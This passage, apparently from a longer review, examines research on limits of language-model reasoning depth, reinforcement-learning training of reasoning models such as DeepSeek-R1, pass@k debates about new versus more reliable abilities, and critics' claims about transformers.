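Accuracy on alliances collapses abruptly, but each update there takes much more work than changing one variable. Ten characters form 45 pairs, and a single new alliance can change the relationship between many of them. With 15 updates, Claude's score rose from zero on the ordinary prompt to 20% when numbered labels marked each character's position. Chapra and colleagues suggest an architectural cause, because attention has no built-in way to keep the characters' sets of relationships separate. They acknowledge that the study's main limitation is its lack of reasoning models. All five models were ordinary language models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results can't show how a model trained to reason at length would perform.

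### A horizon of 19 to 31 steps

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes a stronger claim about architecture. It defines the horizon as the depth at which a model's accuracy without outside tools falls to 50%, and puts it between 19 and 31 steps for twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The main task is to turn one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbours. Sorting 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 takes three swaps: first 3 and 1, then 4 and 2, then 3 and 2. A problem's depth is the smallest number of swaps needed, but any sequence that reaches the target counts as correct. GPT-4o solved 88% of problems that needed up to 10 swaps, 43% of those needing 21 to 30, and 7% of those needing more than 50.

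This is a gradual fall, but it is somewhat faster than a constant error rate would produce. For GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues estimate the chance of an error at step d as

ε(d) = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

so it starts at about 2% and reaches 4% by the 20th step. With a constant error rate of 2%, accuracy would fall to 50% after about 34 steps. With the rising rate, it does so after 22. The researchers attribute the rise to attention becoming more spread out as the text gets longer, which makes it harder to retrieve the current state. However, the problems with more swaps also used longer lists, since a list of eight numbers never needs more than 28 swaps. Their other tasks, some of which keep the size of the state fixed, gave similar horizons.

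The cap of 8,192 visible tokens probably had little effect. GPT-4o wrote about 1,850 tokens on average, and in a sample of 2,880 answers, the researchers excluded only 12 because of the cap or a timeout. But they ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort, and they describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds.

Llama 3.3 70B has a horizon of 28 and GPT-4o one of 22, yet GPT-4o solved more of the problems that needed over 20 swaps (28% compared with 25%). These figures are hard to reconcile, since both can be right only if accuracy drops much more steeply past the horizon for Llama than for GPT-4o.

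### Is the ceiling architectural?

Guo and colleagues' main evidence for an architectural ceiling comes from fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 correct solutions of the shortest possible length. The model's accuracy rose by 6 percentage points on the easiest problems, but only from 18.4% to 19.3% on problems that needed more than 20 swaps. They had reasoned that a gain of less than 3 points on these harder problems would favour an architectural explanation.

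This result shows only that one training recipe failed on one small model. Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiment is a reason not to conclude more, because the training method alone determined whether a network succeeded there. The 5,000 solutions also contained no mistakes, so the model got no practice in noticing and correcting its own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it would take larger models and more examples to tell whether the limit was capacity or data.

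The paper's mathematical analysis doesn't supply the missing proof. It estimates that a single attention layer in a model the size of GPT-4o could distinguish up to 2^18,425 states, while a list of 16 numbers has only about 2^44 possible orders. The paper concludes that total capacity does not limit the models. It gets its rising error rate by fitting a curve to the results, and the measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise.

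They also report that the horizon grows with the square root of a network's width. This finding is based on four models, and they note that total parameter count predicts the horizons equally well. Training also matters, since o3-mini had the longest horizon, which they attribute to its reasoning strategies rather than its architecture.

Results from other tasks make a general ceiling near 31 steps unlikely. GPT-5 needed exact results over far more than 31 steps to keep its running totals in Sinha and colleagues' test and to produce its longest plan in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison. However, those tasks are more repetitive than sorting by swaps.

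Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, make a broader claim, that every prompt has a maximum useful length of reasoning. They treat reasoning as a process in which each step enlarges the existing error and adds some new noise. The reasoning fails when the total error passes a threshold, which happens after about

N* ≈ (1 / 2λ) × ln( 1 + Ψ × (e^(2λ) − 1) / σ² )

steps. Here λ is the rate at which errors grow, σ² is the new noise at each step, and Ψ is the amount of error that the reasoning can tolerate. With λ = 0.1, σ² = 1 and Ψ = 100, the limit is about 16 steps. A tolerance ten times as large raises it only to 27.

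The formula applies only if λ is above zero, meaning that errors grow, so it assumes what it is supposed to explain. If a model checks its work and each step shrinks existing errors by 10%, the total error in this example levels off at about 5 and never reaches 100. Whether errors grow or shrink depends on the model and its training, and Li, Wu and colleagues don't derive it from the architecture.

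Tests of the idea mainly used ten older models with downloadable weights, none of them a reasoning model like o1. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, accuracy fell below 10% when the reasoning ran much past 20 steps. Harder problems usually take more steps, so the length may not have caused the failures.

Some of the scores are also inconsistent. In one table, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters solves 12.5% of the Omni-MATH problems with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and in another, Llama 3.1 70B solves 76.8%. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 is unlikely to explain such a difference, especially since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scores 42.5% in the second table.

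The results from Halo, the researchers' proposed remedy, are evidence against a fixed ceiling. Halo monitors how widely the model's attention spreads. When the accumulated score for this spread gets too high, Halo has the model summarise its progress, deletes the earlier reasoning, and continues from the summary. In the first table, this raised accuracy on Omni-MATH from 12.5% to 42.7%. A rival method that shortens the reasoning reached 40.2%, so the resets themselves may have added little. Neither method required a new architecture. If these figures are right, much of the limit came from how the models handled their own long text, and shortening that text raised it.

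## What changed between GPT-4 and the reasoning models?

The main documented change was in training. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers published their method, started from the same base network as DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. Both models write one token at a time. On the 2024 AIME, V3 solved 39% of the problems and R1 solved 80%. Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably.

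### How rewards for correct answers change a model

In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model learns from its own attempts at a problem instead of from existing text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how this worked for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1:

1. The model receives a question with a known answer and writes 16 attempts. The software picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
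2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs tests if the answer is computer code. The model also earns a reward for using the required layout, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.
3. The software scores each attempt by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the whole group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Limits on each update keep the model from changing too abruptly.

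Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is correct, it scores nearly 4, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This procedure can make a habit more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose a model checks its work in 5% of its attempts and gets 40% of those right, compared with 20% of the rest. Checked attempts then make up nearly 10% of the correct ones. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours checking, and the effect builds over many rounds.

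### R1-Zero's progress over 10,400 steps

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating human solutions because the company suspected it would limit what the model could discover.

| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 15.6% | 77.9% |
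| MATH competition problems, second-hardest level | about 78% | 95% |
| MATH competition problems, hardest level | about 55% | 90% |
| Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" | | 5 to 7 times as many |

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, until it was spending hundreds to thousands of tokens exploring and improving a solution. Both length and accuracy jumped at training step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, so the old cap had evidently limited the model.

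The word counts are weaker evidence of learned checking than they seem, since longer answers contain more of most words. DeepSeek also reports that "wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000, and concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But the new token limit took effect at about the same time and may have contributed to the spikes.

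The model may have learned these habits from existing text rather than inventing them. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used in its initial training included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had seen a significant amount of written reasoning. The company concludes that models "inherently possess substantial potential" for complex reasoning before reinforcement learning begins.

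OpenAI describes o1's training in similar terms but with less detail. Besides correcting mistakes, o1 learned to break difficult steps into simpler ones and to try another approach when the first wasn't working. Its AIME score rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, so some of its remaining errors varied from one attempt to the next. OpenAI keeps o1's full reasoning hidden, which prevents outsiders from measuring how often it corrects itself. (OpenAI's appendix gives GPT-4o 9.3% on the AIME instead of the 12% in its main text.)

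Training that teaches models to correct their mistakes raises their chance of recovering from an error, and the bound in the argument from accumulating errors depends on that chance. This training works through written reasoning, which may help explain why models have improved more slowly at answering directly.

### The habits a model needs beforehand

The same training can help one model far more than another. For *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

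Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, as it began to check its results and abandon failed approaches more often. Llama rarely did either at any point in training.

The researchers looked at four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. To test whether these habits caused the difference, they first trained Llama on example solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but made the other two less common.

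In one control experiment, examples of the same length filled with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone did not help. In another, examples that showed the right habits but ended in wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers. Llama therefore seems to have needed a way of searching more than it needed correct solutions to copy.

Gandhi and colleagues also trained Qwen, which already had these habits, on empty chains of thought before the reinforcement learning. It then stopped exploring the habits and did worse. But this training discouraged Qwen from writing any reasoning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of checking or backtracking. A cleaner test would suppress one habit in a finished reasoning model and leave the rest of its reasoning intact. Their experiment also covered only small models and one game in which trial and error works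 well.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, the solutions may have been there from the start. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

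pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can find solutions, even if it rarely does.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts.

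In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, gradually fell. The researchers concluded that training makes a model choose good solutions more often but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read the models' working on problems they rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. Tests on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass, showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the base model could produce a range of correct solutions, at least for models of this size.

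Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued the opposite in *ProRL*, a 2025 paper whose title states that prolonged reinforcement learning expands reasoning boundaries. The newest results support parts of both positions:

- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In a separate run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when answers in the wrong format could count as correct, so not all of the gain came from better formatting.
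- *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a model with a trillion parameters. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy with one attempt kept climbing. The early rise contradicts the idea that training can only narrow what a model solves. But the paper describes the new reasoning patterns as having been "dormant during pretraining", which is close to what Yue and colleagues would say.

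Whether a model appears unable to solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it gets. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that a base model and its trained version had both failed 16 times. A modified procedure called RL-REPLACE solved each of them at least once, and 9.4% of its attempts were correct. With 256 attempts per problem, that figure fell to 3.6%, because the researchers had chosen problems on which RL-REPLACE had early successes. They therefore did not count the eight as beyond the trained model's reach. A model with a 3.6% chance of success per attempt would fail 16 times in a row more than half the time.

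For reasoning depth, the two positions are closer than they appear. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy per step from 97% to 99.5%, with independent errors and no corrections. Its success rate on a 100-step problem rises from 5% to 61%. The original model would almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so it seems to have had the ability before training. On a 1,000-step problem, the original model would succeed about once in 17 trillion attempts, while the trained model would have an 82% chance of succeeding within 256. Here the ability seems new, although training only made the same steps more reliable.

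GSM8K's problems are too short to show this effect. A fairer test would give the base model and its reasoning-trained version problems of increasing depth, with a fixed number of attempts. If training only improves reliability, the base model's disadvantage should grow predictably with depth.

### OMEGA: combining skills in new ways

Reliability would not be enough for a problem that requires an unfamiliar combination of methods. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with problems that a program generated from about 40 templates. Nouha Dziri, who led the 2023 study of multiplication and puzzles, was one of the two senior researchers. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested three kinds of generalisation.

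The model was trained on the two easiest levels and then tested on harder problems of the same kind. On logic-grid puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points beyond them. By contrast, GPT-3's accuracy collapsed on larger puzzles after ordinary fine-tuning in 2023, though the models and puzzles differ. Accuracy on geometry problems rose by only 8 points beyond the trained levels. On finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%, even after training on the first four.

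In one test of combining two skills, the model practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials. It was then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factoring both gives the answer, x² + 1. Training did not improve accuracy on this combination. Most other combinations gained about 6 points or less, although the model often did well on the separate skills. The best two gained 7.5 and 15 points.

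On problems that need a new strategy, because the familiar method fails or takes far too long, accuracy usually stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems, training lowered the model's accuracy from 70% to 40%, apparently by reinforcing a method that didn't suit the new problems.

These results are evidence of a limit on what a small model learned from this training on 1,000 examples. They don't show that larger reasoning models can't combine skills, because Sun and colleagues ran the training experiments only on 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on increasingly complex problems, and the accuracy of all four fell from high to near zero. On one kind of problem, accuracy at the highest level of complexity stayed at zero even with dozens of attempts, so occasional mistakes probably don't fully explain the failures.

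R1's visible reasoning suggests two other causes. At the easiest level, about 38% of its wrong answers came after it had found the right one and then replaced it, so checking can introduce errors as well as fix them. On problems about the rank of a matrix, which can be found by a standard procedure, R1 spent about 65% of its tokens on calculation at the first level but less than 40% at the seventh, where it guessed more. The calculations it did make became more accurate, so accumulating arithmetic errors can't account for all of the decline. An AI model, o4-mini, classified these steps, so the exact shares are uncertain.

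### What the critics have said since

In *OMEGA*, Dziri and her co-authors acknowledge that written reasoning with backtracking brings significant benefits, but maintain that "transformers' autoregressive nature still compounds early mistakes", which largely repeats the 2023 explanation. Their evidence only partly fits this explanation. R1's tendency to guess instead of calculating is a strategy that training might change, and the experiments never compared transformers with another architecture.

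Kambhampati now objects on different grounds. According to PPC Land, he thinks reasoning models absorbed the signals of outside checkers during training, which in effect added synthetic "reasoning webs" to their training data. In April 2025, he wrote that neither ordinary language models nor reasoning models can go beyond "humanity's knowledge closure", as he thinks true discoveries require. He called both kinds "great as force multipliers" and argued that an AI system would have to act in the real world to learn more.

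The first part of this view fits the way R1-Zero learned, since a program's checks shaped its reasoning. It also fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, because a trace can be useful without being a sound argument. But meaningless tokens failed, which shows that the content of the traces matters. The claim that language models cannot plan became much harder to defend as planning scores rose, but the claim about discovery is separate.

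LeCun has also widened his criticism. In April 2025, he wrote that AI systems need to learn "mental models of the world" to invent things or handle situations they were not trained for. This objection is about what models know. That September, he was still making his older argument about the length of their answers.

### Refuted, or made about a different system?

R1's success contradicts the broadest claims of Dziri and colleagues and of LeCun, because those claims were about models that write one token at a time, as R1 still does.

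Dziri and colleagues' narrower claims are harder to judge. They wrote that *instructing* a model to write out its steps would not solve the problem, but DeepSeek trained its model to write them out. R1-Zero also doesn't test their claim that systematic problem-solving does not emerge from ordinary next-token training, because DeepSeek used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's smaller models challenge that claim more seriously, because the company trained them by next-token prediction on 800,000 examples that demonstrated R1's way of reasoning. Yue and colleagues found that one of these models solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each had. Next-token training can therefore teach better reasoning if the text demonstrates it, although this doesn't prove that the model learned procedures that work at any length.

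Kambhampati's group classed o1 separately, so it can say that its claims were about the kind of system that reasoning models replaced. But claims limited in this way could not predict what the same type of network would do after different training. Peng and colleagues' theorems are unaffected because none covers a many-layer model that writes out its steps.
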